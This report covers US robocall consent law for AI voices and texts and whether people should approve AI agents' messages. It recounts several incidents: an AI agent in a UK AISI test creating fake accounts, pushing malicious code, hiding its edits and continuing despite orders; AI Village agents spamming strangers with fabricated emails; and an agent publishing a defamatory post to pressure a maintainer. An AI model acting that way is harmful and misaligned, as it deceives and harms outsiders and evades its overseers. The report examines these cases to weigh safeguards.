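| *Gaza* | Opened a customer's account and clicked the number in it | No |
| *Gragg* | Pressed "accept" to send a text | No |
| *Pozo*, *Meier* | Clicked a number that the software displayed | No |
| *Duran* | Clicked "send" once for hundreds of texts | Yes |

The person in *Jenkins* controlled both the audience and the wording. The LiveVox clicker controlled neither, but the legal result was the same. The clicker differed from La Boom's employee in the number of clicks per message.

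### Texts sent one at a time

In June 2020 the FCC's consumer bureau considered a request from the P2P Alliance, an industry group, to confirm that peer-to-peer texting platforms were not autodialers. Political campaigns often use these platforms. The software loads a contact and a prepared message, a volunteer presses send, and the next contact appears.

The bureau agreed in general terms that a platform is not an autodialer if it cannot send a text unless a person actively dials each number by hand, no matter how many texts it sends. The bureau had too little information about how particular platforms worked to approve any of them, so it left open whether pressing send on a message that the software has already addressed and written counts as dialing by hand.

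### Facebook v. Duguid

The Supreme Court made most of this argument obsolete less than a year later. Noah Duguid had no Facebook account, but he kept receiving texts warning him that someone had tried to log in to one. Facebook's system sent the texts automatically to phone numbers it had on file. No employee clicked anything, so Facebook would have had trouble passing the human intervention test.

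In April 2021, in *Facebook v. Duguid*, the Court ruled for Facebook without dissent. It held that the words after the comma apply to both verbs before it, so equipment is an autodialer only if it can use a random or sequential number generator to store or produce telephone numbers. Facebook's system did neither. In a footnote, the Court also declined to define an autodialer by how much automation is too much, because every device needs some human involvement.

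Some plaintiffs then argued that a system counts as an autodialer if it uses a random number generator to decide the order in which it contacts people on a stored list. The federal appeals court in California rejected that theory in *Borden v. eFinancial* (2022), holding that the generator must produce the telephone numbers themselves. Judges must still follow the Supreme Court's interpretation of the law, although they no longer have to follow the FCC's after *McLaughlin*.

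A company can now text its whole customer list by machine without the system counting as an autodialer, so the federal autodialer rule requires neither the recipients' consent nor an employee's click. This applies to most texts that an AI agent would send, because an agent that chases invoices or follows up enquiries takes its telephone numbers from a ledger or customer database and does not need to generate them.

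### The rules that still cover texts to a stored list

The do-not-call rules apply whatever equipment the sender uses. Each telemarketer must respect the national registry and keep its own list of people who have asked it to stop. In a 2023 order, the FCC added text messages to the registry rules. Since *McLaughlin*, trial judges have disagreed about whether the recipient of a text can sue under this part of the Act, which refers to telephone calls.

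These rules would change little for the widget supplier. If its AI agent texts a customer about an unpaid invoice, the agent does not use an autodialer and the text is not a sales pitch. Adding a line about mini-widgets would make it one, but the do-not-call registry does not bar sales texts to a recent customer who has not told the supplier to stop. Federal law therefore allows the supplier to send the text without anyone's prior agreement, much like a marketing email.

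Some states have written wider definitions. In 2021 Florida began to require written consent for sales calls and texts made with an automated system for the "selection or dialing" of telephone numbers. The law did not mention a number generator. Many lawsuits followed, and in 2023 the legislature changed "or" to "and" and limited the requirement to unsolicited messages, which excludes those sent to existing customers. It also required people to reply "stop" and wait 15 days before suing over texts. Oklahoma in 2022 and Maryland in 2023 passed laws that used Florida's original "or".

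That one word could determine whether a human click helps the seller. In a click-to-dial system, software selects the number and a person launches the call. Under the Oklahoma and Maryland wording, automated selection alone appears to be enough to require consent, so the click would not help. Under Florida's present wording, the seller can argue that the click makes the dialing manual. An AI agent that decides which strangers to text and then sends the messages appears to automate both steps, and so to need consent in all three states. A Florida business might therefore still have a reason to have a person press "send".

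### What the click was worth

When a legal test depends only on whether a human acted, a company can pass it with a human who doesn't judge whether the call should be made. Stellar's clickers did not have to know who the debtor was, whether the number was right or whether anyone had complained. If the longest log is correct, they confirmed 46 calls to the wrong man. A clicker who had seen Pozo's letter and had the authority to refuse could have prevented most of them.

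Defenders of the click can argue that it at least limited the number of calls. Hilton Grand Vacations called such equipment slower and more expensive, which suggests the click was a real burden, although the company had an interest in appearing careful. CallHub, which sells "manually approved calling" to political campaigns, advertises speeds that rival autodialers in *The TCPA compliant dialer built for winning campaigns*, and its *FastClick Dialer* claims that the product can "outpace most automated dialers". These are advertising claims, but both companies' accounts could be true, because a business can make up the lost speed by paying more people to click. None of the rulings compares how many calls a business made before and after it adopted a click system.

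The closers probably limited call volume more than the clickers did. LiveVox's software showed no numbers to click unless a closer was free, so a company could not make more calls than its staff could handle. This also prevented the silent calls that a predictive dialer can produce when more people answer than there are staff to talk to them. But the software enforced this limit and could have done so without a clicker.

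The other possible benefit is that the person who clicked can account for the call, but the evidence for this is weak. In *Pozo*, the evidence about the dialing system came from Stellar's dialer manager and a LiveVox executive. The judge named none of the people who clicked, Stellar had no recordings of its calls to Pozo, and the parties could not agree on how many calls Stellar had made.

The judge let Pozo's harassment claim against Stellar proceed under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act. But that law covers only debt collection, and for repeated calls the plaintiff has to show an intent to annoy, abuse or harass. Under the TCPA, 46 calls without consent could have cost Stellar $23,000 even if every one was an honest mistake, but it owed nothing because of the clicks.

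Hilton's expert testified that its clickers could decide not to call a number on their screen, while Collins argued that the clickers in his case could not. A click is a more meaningful check if the person can refuse, but the courts did not require that. The need for a free closer also limited the number of calls. An AI agent's texts would not have that limit, because nobody has to be free to talk when a text arrives. If a person clicked to release each text, the only limit on volume would be how fast that person was willing to click.

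## AI-generated voices under the consent rule

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call that used an AI clone of President Biden's voice. It suggested that they skip the primary and "save" their votes for the general election.

Investigators traced the calls to Life Corporation and found that the phone company Lingo Telecom had carried many of them, according to ASIS International's *FCC Bans Robocalls Using AI-Generated Voices*. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, then admitted commissioning the message and said he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. Lingo agreed in August 2024 to pay $1 million, and the FCC fined Kramer $6 million the following month. New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him of every charge in June 2025.

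The FCC fined Kramer because the calls displayed someone else's telephone number, and it pursued Lingo for vouching for that number with the digital signature that phone companies attach to calls. Neither penalty was for calling people without their consent. Any recorded message to a mobile phone already required consent, whether a person or a program had produced the voice. The law was less clear about a program that talks to people live.

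### What the FCC decided

The FCC began asking about AI calls in November 2023. It issued its ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), on 8 February 2024, less than three weeks after the New Hampshire calls. All the commissioners voted for it.

The TCPA restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" but defines neither word. The FCC concluded that a cloned or synthetic voice is artificial because no person is speaking the message. It pointed out that a federal appeals court had already described artificial voices as including human-sounding voices generated by AI. Attorneys general from 26 states and USTelecom, a trade association for phone companies, supported the FCC's reading, and no commenter opposed it.

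Robocalls with AI-generated voices are legal if the caller follows the same rules as for any other artificial voice, as the law firm Wiley explained in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024). The headline of the FCC's press release, "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal", was misleading. A business whose AI agent phones people must get their consent first, in writing if the call contains advertising, unless an exemption applies. The call must begin by identifying the business responsible for it, and a sales call must also give the recipient a way to opt out. The business does not have to disclose that the voice is AI.

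Adding a human helped callers in the autodialer cases, but it does not help them here. With "soundboard" software, a worker listens to the customer and plays recorded clips in reply. The worker chooses every sentence the customer hears, which is far more control than the clickers had, but the FCC decided in 2020 that these calls still need the customer's consent. In 2024 it applied the same reasoning to AI and refused to make an exception for technology that supposedly matches a live agent.

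The ruling covers only voices, and it does not require consent for text that AI writes, as Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC rules voice cloned robocalls are covered by the TCPA* (2024) notes. An agent therefore needs consent to phone a customer's mobile about an unpaid invoice, but usually doesn't need it to text the same words to a number from a customer list, because it isn't using an autodialer.

Since *McLaughlin*, judges have been free to reject the FCC's interpretation. They are probably less likely to reject it than most FCC interpretations, because it relies on the ordinary meaning of "artificial" and a court had already read the word in much the same way.

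### The proposal for calls made with AI

In August 2024 the FCC proposed additional rules for AI calls, published in the Federal Register (2024) that September. The proposal defined an "AI-generated call" as an outbound call that uses machine learning or similar computing methods to produce an artificial or prerecorded voice or a text. The definition names large language models and predictive algorithms. It excludes systems that answer calls from customers, and it covers texts only if the sender uses an autodialer.

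Callers would have had two new duties. The first would have been to disclose clearly, when asking for consent, that it may cover AI-generated calls. For sales calls, the written agreement would have had to authorise such calls specifically. The second would have been to say, at the start of each call with an AI-generated voice, that they were using AI.

The FCC also asked whether a special tone or icon should identify these calls, and whether people should be able to refuse AI voices while still getting a company's other robocalls. It proposed to exempt people with speech or hearing disabilities who use a synthetic voice to make their own calls. Without an exemption, someone who types each sentence for a program to speak may need consent to phone a friend's mobile, because the voice is artificial even though the caller has approved every word.

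Four consumer and privacy groups supported stricter rules for some AI calls but thought the FCC's definition covered too many. In the National Consumer Law Center's *Reply Comments in Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024), they argued that a synthetic voice reading an appointment time needs no extra consent or disclosure, because a person chose the words and it makes no difference to the patient whether the voice is human or synthetic.

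The groups wanted both new duties to apply also to calls in which AI holds a conversation, and to calls that imitate a particular person or falsely claim to come from a particular business or government body. They argued that someone who agreed to recorded calls has not agreed to either of these. They also pointed out that people cannot refuse or withdraw consent to an AI conversation if they don't know they are having one. Under their plan, consent would cover only calls that began with the disclosure, so a company that left it out would be calling without consent and could owe damages.

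Much of their evidence concerns crime. In one case, a mother in Georgia heard what sounded like her daughter, followed by a man demanding $50,000. These rules would do little to prevent such crimes, because a criminal who fakes a kidnapping will not ask for consent or disclose that the voice is synthetic.

The argument is stronger for lawful businesses. The groups describe a hypothetical debt collector's AI system that asks questions to find out how much someone can pay, then presses for payment. The person might answer differently if they knew they were talking to a machine. The system might also state something false, or press some groups of people harder than others because of biases in its training data. A company could build such a system today, and federal robocall rules would not require the company to reveal that the caller is an AI.

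The main objections to new duties concern cost and existing consents, and the FCC raised many of them in its own questions. Many large companies have collected consent for years and rely on it to make large numbers of calls every day. New consent wording could force them to ask everyone again, or expose them to lawsuits over calls that are now lawful. Customers might miss calls they want while companies wait for new consent, so the FCC asked whether to let existing consents stand indefinitely or for a limited time. It also worried about small callers, and about confusing people who had consented to one kind of artificial voice but not another. Many commenters also opposed extra consent for simple informational calls, and the National Consumer Law Center agreed with them on this point.

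These objections are reasonable for recorded reminders, because a customer who agreed to them years ago gets roughly the same call today. They are weaker for an AI agent that can negotiate, because a person who agreed to automated calls in 2015 was probably expecting a recording.

More than two years later, the FCC does not appear to have adopted or withdrawn the proposal. The FCC's summary of the TCPA order it drafted in September 2026 lists no rules on AI calls. In October 2025, the commission also proposed to simplify or eliminate several rules that it considered outdated or harmful to consumers, according to Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling*.

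### Approving a conversation before it happens

A manager can listen to a recorded message before the business sends it. If the recording contains a mistake, the manager can fix it for every recipient with one correction.

Because a voice agent chooses its words during the call, partly in response to what the customer says, nobody can approve the whole conversation in advance. The business can approve the agent's instructions, its opening sentence and the subjects it may discuss. It can also approve each call by having an employee check the name, number and purpose before the agent dials.

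Having a person approve each sentence during the call is hardly practical either. In many voice systems, a language model writes a reply as text and a second program reads it aloud. Software can check that text in a fraction of a second, but a person would need several seconds, and the customer would hear silence after every question. A soundboard avoids this delay because the worker picks from clips the company has already recorded and checked, but it limits the conversation to what the company anticipated.

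Human salespeople improvise too, and Rule 2210 leaves their unscripted talk to training and supervision. However, a business can run hundreds of copies of a faulty agent at once, while a badly trained broker can hold only one conversation at a time.

### A reminder that becomes a sales call

Suppose a customer books her car in for a service and gives the garage her mobile number. The booking form says the garage may use automated calls to remind her of appointments, but it does not mention advertising. A few days before the service, the garage's AI agent calls her.

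| What the agent does | Is her consent enough under the FCC's rules? |
|---|---|
| Reminds her of the appointment on Tuesday | Yes |
| Moves the appointment to Thursday at her request | Yes |
| Answers her question about the price of new tyres | Arguable |
| Offers her a discount on new tyres without being asked | No, because advertising needs written consent |

The first two calls fall within her consent. In the third, the garage can argue that she raised the subject and the agent only answered. Her lawyer could reply that any talk of tyres and prices advertises the garage's products, whoever started it.

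The fourth call is much harder to defend. The FCC's rule requires written consent for a call that "includes or introduces an advertisement", and the form covers only reminders. The FCC also said in 2012, in a passage the National Consumer Law Center quotes, that people who give a number for service calls do not necessarily expect sales calls.

If the agent transferred an interested customer to a human salesperson, the call would probably still need consent. It began with an artificial voice, and the word "introduces" seems to cover a call that leads into a sales pitch.

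The garage would have a better defence in Texas, Louisiana or Mississippi, where it could cite *Bradford*. But the calls in that case concerned a service the customer had already bought, and a judge might not apply the same reasoning to calls about tyres.

The call's legal category can change after the customer answers, which is awkward for the garage. The call is a lawful reminder when her phone rings. If the agent then finds in her records that her tyres are four years old and mentions the discount, the call becomes one for which the garage needed her signature beforehand.

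Suppose the agent makes 3,000 reminder calls in a month and offers tyres in 2% of them. Those 60 calls could cost the garage $30,000 at $500 each, or up to $90,000 if it acted knowingly. An owner who listened to 20 randomly chosen calls would have about a two-in-three chance of hearing no offer. A prerecorded message would be the same on every call, so the owner would only have to listen to it once.

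The FCC's 2024 proposal would not prevent this. The customer would know she was talking to an AI, and might have agreed to that on the form, but she still would not have agreed to hear about tyres. The garage could do more by telling the agent never to raise other products and by having software block any reply that contains an unrequested offer. It could also ask customers for written consent to advertising when they book, which would make the fourth call lawful as well. The customer's only protection against a bad offer would then be whatever checks the garage chose to make.

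### Political calls without consent

On 31 August 2026, Club for Growth, a conservative economic policy group, asked the FCC to remove the prior consent requirement for noncommercial political calls made to mobile phones with an artificial or recorded voice. The exemption would apply to any caller. The group said that it and its political committees wanted to use AI calling tools before the midterm elections on 3 November.

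The petition would set the same conditions that already govern such calls to home landlines, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026). A caller could ring each number no more than three times in 30 days, and would have to provide an automated way to opt out and keep a list of people who had asked not to be called. The calls would also have to be free to the recipient.

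Club for Growth's main argument, made by its president, David McIntosh, is that talking to voters deserves at least as much constitutional protection as a parcel notice, which the FCC already exempts from the consent rule. ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) reports that the group also says AI calls would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate.

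The comparison with landlines is fair, because a campaign may already play a recorded message to a home landline without consent, and many households no longer have a landline. The comparison with deliveries is weaker. The FCC lets a courier send a short notice about a package the recipient is expecting, and limits the notice's purpose. A political agent could talk about anything that might win a vote, to someone who has never heard of the group calling.

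*Barr* is also an awkward precedent for the free-speech argument. When political consultants made a similar complaint in that case, the Supreme Court removed the debt collectors' exception instead of extending it to the consultants. A court that thought the FCC was unfairly favouring couriers could remove the couriers' exception too.

Opponents expect the limits to achieve little. In *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, written for the National Consumer Law Center, Rouzer (2026) argues that the three-call limit is meaningless when so many campaigns, political action committees and non-profits could call. If 20 groups each used their full allowance, a voter could get 60 calls in a month. Callers would also have 10 days to act on an opt-out, so someone who opted out on 24 October could still get calls until election day. Commercial callers currently have slightly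 longer, ten business days, but their calls aren't usually tied to a single date.

Rouzer also worries about what the agents would say. AI chatbots sometimes invent facts or flatter the people they talk to, and Rouzer argues that such conversations could push voters towards extremism. This risk is greater with a talking agent than with a recorded advertisement, because no campaign could review the conversations beforehand. But Rouzer cites no evidence that political phone agents have had this effect.

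Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told the Associated Press that the change could weaken a major deterrent, although some laws against deception and voter intimidation would still apply.

Some evidence supports Harper's point. In 2020 the hoaxers Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman arranged calls to tens of thousands of people in majority-Black areas, falsely warning that voting by mail could lead to arrest and debt collection. The FCC fined them about $5.1 million under the TCPA. Consent law let the FCC punish a deceptive political call without proving that it was deceptive. If the FCC granted the petition, a political caller who stayed within the limits would no longer face that penalty, and prosecutors would have to rely on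 laws about the message itself. Kramer's acquittal suggests that this can be difficult.

The FCC took comments until 5 October and replies until 19 October, and the Associated Press reported that it could rule by late October. The petition was still pending on 20 October, according to The Dispute Index, and the FCC does not appear to have ruled since. The midterms have now passed, but the request was not limited to them.

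The same notice, the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026), also invited comments on a petition from Joe Shields. In May, Shields asked the FCC to declare that a texting system is an autodialer if it uses a "perfunctory human being" only to click "send" on thousands of texts an hour. His description fits many of the systems that courts accepted before 2021. But the definition of an autodialer has not depended on human involvement since *Facebook v. Duguid*, so judges could ignore an FCC declaration in Shields's favor.

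## Messages AI agents have sent, and what products ask before sending

Debt collectors' clickers had to be at their desks to launch each call. In three well-documented cases between December 2025 and July 2026, AI agents contacted strangers, apparently without anyone on the sender's side reading the messages first.

### Fake accounts in a security test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests how useful new AI models could be to hackers. In July 2026 it told agents to find a protected piece of data on a simulated computer network. It ran the challenge 122 times using seven models. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do.

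Agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. It researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, and created several fake accounts to pressure one of them into approving the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful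 code.

Nobody at AISI read any of this before it went out. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on the morning of 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run within about an hour.

By then people outside AISI had limited the damage. The maintainer refused the code despite the fake accounts. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it only inside an isolated environment. AISI later worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had contacted. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only "human vigilance" separated success from failure.

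Open-source projects already have a form of sign-off for each action. Anyone can propose a change, but a maintainer must accept it before the code enters the project. In this case that check worked, and the recipient was the one who made it. No one had to approve the agent's comments and direct messages, so they reached people as soon as the agent sent them.

AISI's test conditions explain part of the behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without exceeding the intended limits. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had seemed unnecessary for models trained to behave well. But some agents exceeded the limits even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly.

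Another possible explanation is that Mythos 5 mistook the maintainer for part of the simulation, as its reasoning often described them that way. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. They took a summary of the agent's work from just before it submitted the malicious code and added statements suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

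With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it kept attacking. With 16 additions, it attacked in every sample the researchers observed. When they also added a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples. An operator would normally put such an order in the agent's instructions, where it might work better than in a summary.

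Six of the seven models in this experiment, including Mythos 5, frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. For three of the six, the contradiction was no longer clear when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing it.

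A product that lets the agent decide when to ask permission relies on the agent noticing possible harm. A model can correctly answer "would this harm someone?" and still fail to apply that answer in the middle of a long task. In the runs where models attacked, they raised the possibility of real harm in only 11% to 57% of cases, depending on the model. Software that holds every message until a person approves it does not rely on the agent's judgement about when to ask.

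AISI paused its riskiest tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes AISI made: it restricted internet access, introduced monitoring during the tests, and reassessed how it designs them. It resumed most testing around the start of October. AISI had said that the new monitoring should be able to block an action as it happens, which makes the monitoring closer to the software that screens brokers' correspondence than to a principal who reads each advertisement.

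More than one company's models need such controls. In September, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that OpenAI's newer model attacked out-of-bounds targets more often than two of its predecessors did. AISI simulated all of these cases, so nobody outside received a message.

### Thank-you emails from the AI Village

The AI Village is a long-running experiment by the non-profit Sage. Its organisers give a group of AI agents computers, email accounts and, usually, a new goal each week. On 22 December 2025 they told ten agents to perform "random acts of kindness" for as many people as possible. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

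AI agents in an AI Digest project sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to software developers and educators, according to the project's page, *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025). One went to Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (2025), Simon Willison reconstructed what happened from the project's public logs.

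On Christmas Day, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 reported that it had found Pike's address. Six minutes later it reported that it had sent him an email praising four decades of his work. To make sure the email had gone out, it looked for the "message sent" notice and confirmed that the number of emails in its sent folder had risen from 58 to 59. No human had reviewed the email, and nobody had asked whether Pike wanted it. Pike responded with a public post saying that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry.

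Other recipients complained directly. Guido van Rossum, who created the Python language, replied only "Stop." Dan Abramov, another developer, asked the agent to tell the whole village that spamming people was not kindness. On 26 December the organisers banned emails to anyone who had not contacted the agents first. That day they also banned comments and proposed code changes on GitHub, which some agents had started preparing instead of emails.

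Over two weeks that autumn, four agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most contained factual errors or fabrications. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so many emails probably reached nobody. The organisers could stop further emails but could not withdraw those that people had already read. Adam Binksmith, who helped create the project, thought the emails had wasted very little time overall, but conceded that the organisers should probably have changed the agents' instructions earlier.

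The email to Pike had a different fault, which was that he didn't want it. A reviewer who checked only the facts might have approved it. Willison objected to the project letting agents write to strangers without human review, rather than to agents making mistakes. Pike had not consented to hear from the agent, but US law generally doesn't require consent for email.

AI Village has since started requiring approval before an agent contacts a real person or posts on a website meant for humans. The agent must submit the recipient and the content to the organisers, who approve or deny the request. According to the project's FAQ, they approve a message only if it should provide "substantial value to the human recipient". They adopted the system because agents often overestimated how useful their messages would be to people, or did not consider their usefulness at all.

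This standard is unusual because it makes a reviewer on the sender's side consider what the recipient would want, which a principal at a brokerage doesn't have to do. The organisers have no product to sell, which probably makes it easier for them to refuse approval. Agents don't need approval to reply to people who wrote to them first, or to contact AI systems outside the village.

The safeguard still relies partly on the agents' obedience. If the organisers deny a request, they prompt the agent not to send the message. An agent with general use of a computer might have other ways to communicate, so the form alone might not stop it. AISI's experiment gives reason to doubt that every agent will obey the instruction.

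Waiting for approval also has a drawback, as the agents found on the day of the ban. They built a web form where people could ask for help, so that they would contact only those who wanted it. They sent the organisers a detailed request for approval and checked for an answer all afternoon while they finished the work, but none came that day.

### An attack on a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make the software faster. Shambaugh rejected it because matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code and he had set the task aside for beginners to learn from. The agent then replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him (Willison, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*).

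The post was about 1,100 words long and, according to Shambaugh, defamed him and tried to shame him into accepting the code. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* quotes the agent's operator, who later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people set up their own agents. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog frequently about its work.

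The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The agent's reports of comments on its code gave the operator a chance to step in, but the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the post drew complaints, the operator's only reported response was to tell the agent to act more professionally. The agent kept running for six days.

Nobody can verify this account because the operator is anonymous, but the agent's GitHub activity supports it to some extent. Shambaugh found that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the post eight hours into that stretch. He estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it or prompted it by hand in a chat. If the operator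 did approve the post, a rule that required only somebody's approval would not have prevented it.

The agent published an apology but did not take down its attack post, which had already spread. About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its post instead of his account or the original discussion. The technology site Ars Technica covered the story using quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. It then withdrew the article and apologised. Readers can demand this of a publication with a name and an editor. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

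Matplotlib's rule, like AISI's unwitting maintainer, kept the agent's code out of the project, but it couldn't keep a post off the agent's own website. Only the operator could have done that, and the operator had chosen to read the blog after publication instead of answering the agent's messages.

In May 2026 Willison (2026) criticised another experiment, in which an agent that ordered supplies often sent several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change mistaken orders. Even if an order can be cancelled, somebody at the supplier has to read the emails and do the work. Willison thinks that people who run such experiments should approve any outbound action that affects others.

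### When products ask

Companies that sell agents generally build in requests for confirmation rather than leaving this to each operator. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all done so for agents that use a web browser, and each describes sending or publishing something as a reason to ask.

OpenAI published the most detailed measurements for Operator, an agent it released in January 2025 and later replaced. The *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that an early version without safeguards made 13 troublesome errors in 100 typical tasks. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or potentially serious, including an email sent to the wrong person.

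OpenAI therefore trained Operator to ask the user before completing an action that affects the outside world, such as placing an order or sending an email. OpenAI tested Operator on 607 tasks in 20 risky categories, and on average it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. If that average applied to email, an agent that sent 50 emails a day would send about four without asking. On certain sites, including email services, Operator also paused when the user stopped watching.

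The 92% figure is for a model that is almost two years old, and newer ones may do better. But training will probably never make a model request confirmation every time, so ordinary software has to enforce this step, as in the office assistant from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*.

Before Chrome's AI agent sends a message or completes a purchase, it asks for permission or leaves the last step to the user, according to Google's *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025). It also asks before it visits certain sensitive sites, such as those of banks. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025) lists publishing, purchasing and sharing personal data as actions that need the user's agreement. Publishing is the kind of action that hurt Shambaugh. Google's examples would more obviously cover the email to Pike, and OpenAI's general description would cover both cases.

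A browser agent works in a visible window, so the user can usually read the draft on the page before deciding whether to approve it. Users are less likely to see the draft when an agent sends email through a background connection, so the product has to display the recipient and the text. The AI Village's form has fields for both, and Intuit also explains the tone of its payment reminders.

Users can often turn off some of these requests for approval. Anthropic's browser pilot included an experimental autonomous mode in which the agent asked much less often but kept some safeguards for highly sensitive actions. The lasting permissions in Claude Code save time when the agent repeatedly runs the same harmless test. They would be riskier for email, because a user who lets the agent use the mail program has not checked the next message's content or recipient.

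### How people answer the prompts

Users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Anthropic worries that people who approve so many prompts stop paying close attention.

The figure alone can't show whether they do. If 93 of every 100 requests are harmless, a careful user should approve 93, but if 99 are harmless, users who approve 93 are refusing some good requests. FINRA's figures on faulty advertisements have a similar gap, because nobody knows how many drafts principals corrected before filing. Judging either kind of reviewer requires knowing how many bad items they saw and how many of those they stopped.

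Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That works for code on the user's own computer, where there is often time to undo a mistake, but it is too late to step in once the agent has sent an email.

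Auto mode replaces many human approvals with a second AI model that checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be considerably higher or lower. Anthropic did not publish a matching figure for people, so it is unclear whether the model catches more or fewer of these actions than a tired user would.

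*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025) describes the most relevant experiment on whether people catch bad drafts. Twenty primary care doctors answered messages from simulated patients. They received AI-written drafts that they could edit or discard, and the researchers had planted errors in four of the drafts. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors. They sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

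These doctors knew the subject and were better qualified than most people who approve an agent's email. But the simulation was small, and a mistake would not have harmed a real patient. The doctors might have been more careful in their own clinics, or less careful at the end of a long day with a full inbox.

The result also applies better to messages with subtle errors than to messages that are obviously objectionable. Finding a wrong medical detail in a fluent reply requires close reading and specialist knowledge. To catch a false surcharge in one of the widget supplier's payment reminders, the owner has to compare the email with the account. But an operator could see at a glance that an agent had written 1,100 words attacking a named volunteer, or was about to open a second account under a false name. A reviewer who misses two-thirds of subtle errors might still stop nearly all messages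 like these, if the product shows them to someone willing to refuse.

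## The arguments for and against sign-off on each agent message

Outside regulated trades such as brokerage, US law generally doesn't require anyone to read an AI agent's message before it is sent. The programmer Simon Willison has argued that somebody should. After the thank-you email to Rob Pike, he wrote that the decision to contact a stranger and take up their time "needs to remain a uniquely human decision". He was asking operators to behave better, not proposing a law, but his reasons would also support one.

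### Why a person should approve each message

An operator can undo many of an agent's mistakes, such as a wrong ledger entry, before they affect anyone else, but a message affects its recipient as soon as they read it, and copies may survive a retraction. AI Weirdness' *It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent is?* quotes Scott Shambaugh's worry that a future employer might ask a chatbot to assess him, and that the chatbot might find an agent's attack on him and report that he is a prejudiced hypocrite.

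The sender can correct some mistakes with a second message, but that makes more work for the recipient. Willison's *111 posts tagged “ai-agents”* describes an agent running a café in Stockholm that applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit. It enclosed a sketch it had generated without having seen the street. The police sent the application back for revision, so public employees dealt with a fault that the agent's operator could have spotted.

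The person who runs an agent has chosen to accept its mistakes in return for its work, but the recipient has not. Writing a personal email takes several minutes, which limits how many strangers one person can bother. Agents remove that limit, and a duty to read each message would partly restore it. This is a reason to restrict agents more tightly than people, even though American companies are already allowed to email strangers without asking first.

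Sign-off can also give the recipient someone to hold responsible. A brokerage keeps a record of which principal approved an advertisement, but the email to Pike was signed by Claude Opus 4.5. Willison saw comments from people outraged at Anthropic, which had no part in the experiment. In Shambaugh's case, six days passed before someone claiming to be the operator came forward. If an approver's name had been on record, Shambaugh could have found out sooner whom to ask for a retraction, or whom to sue.

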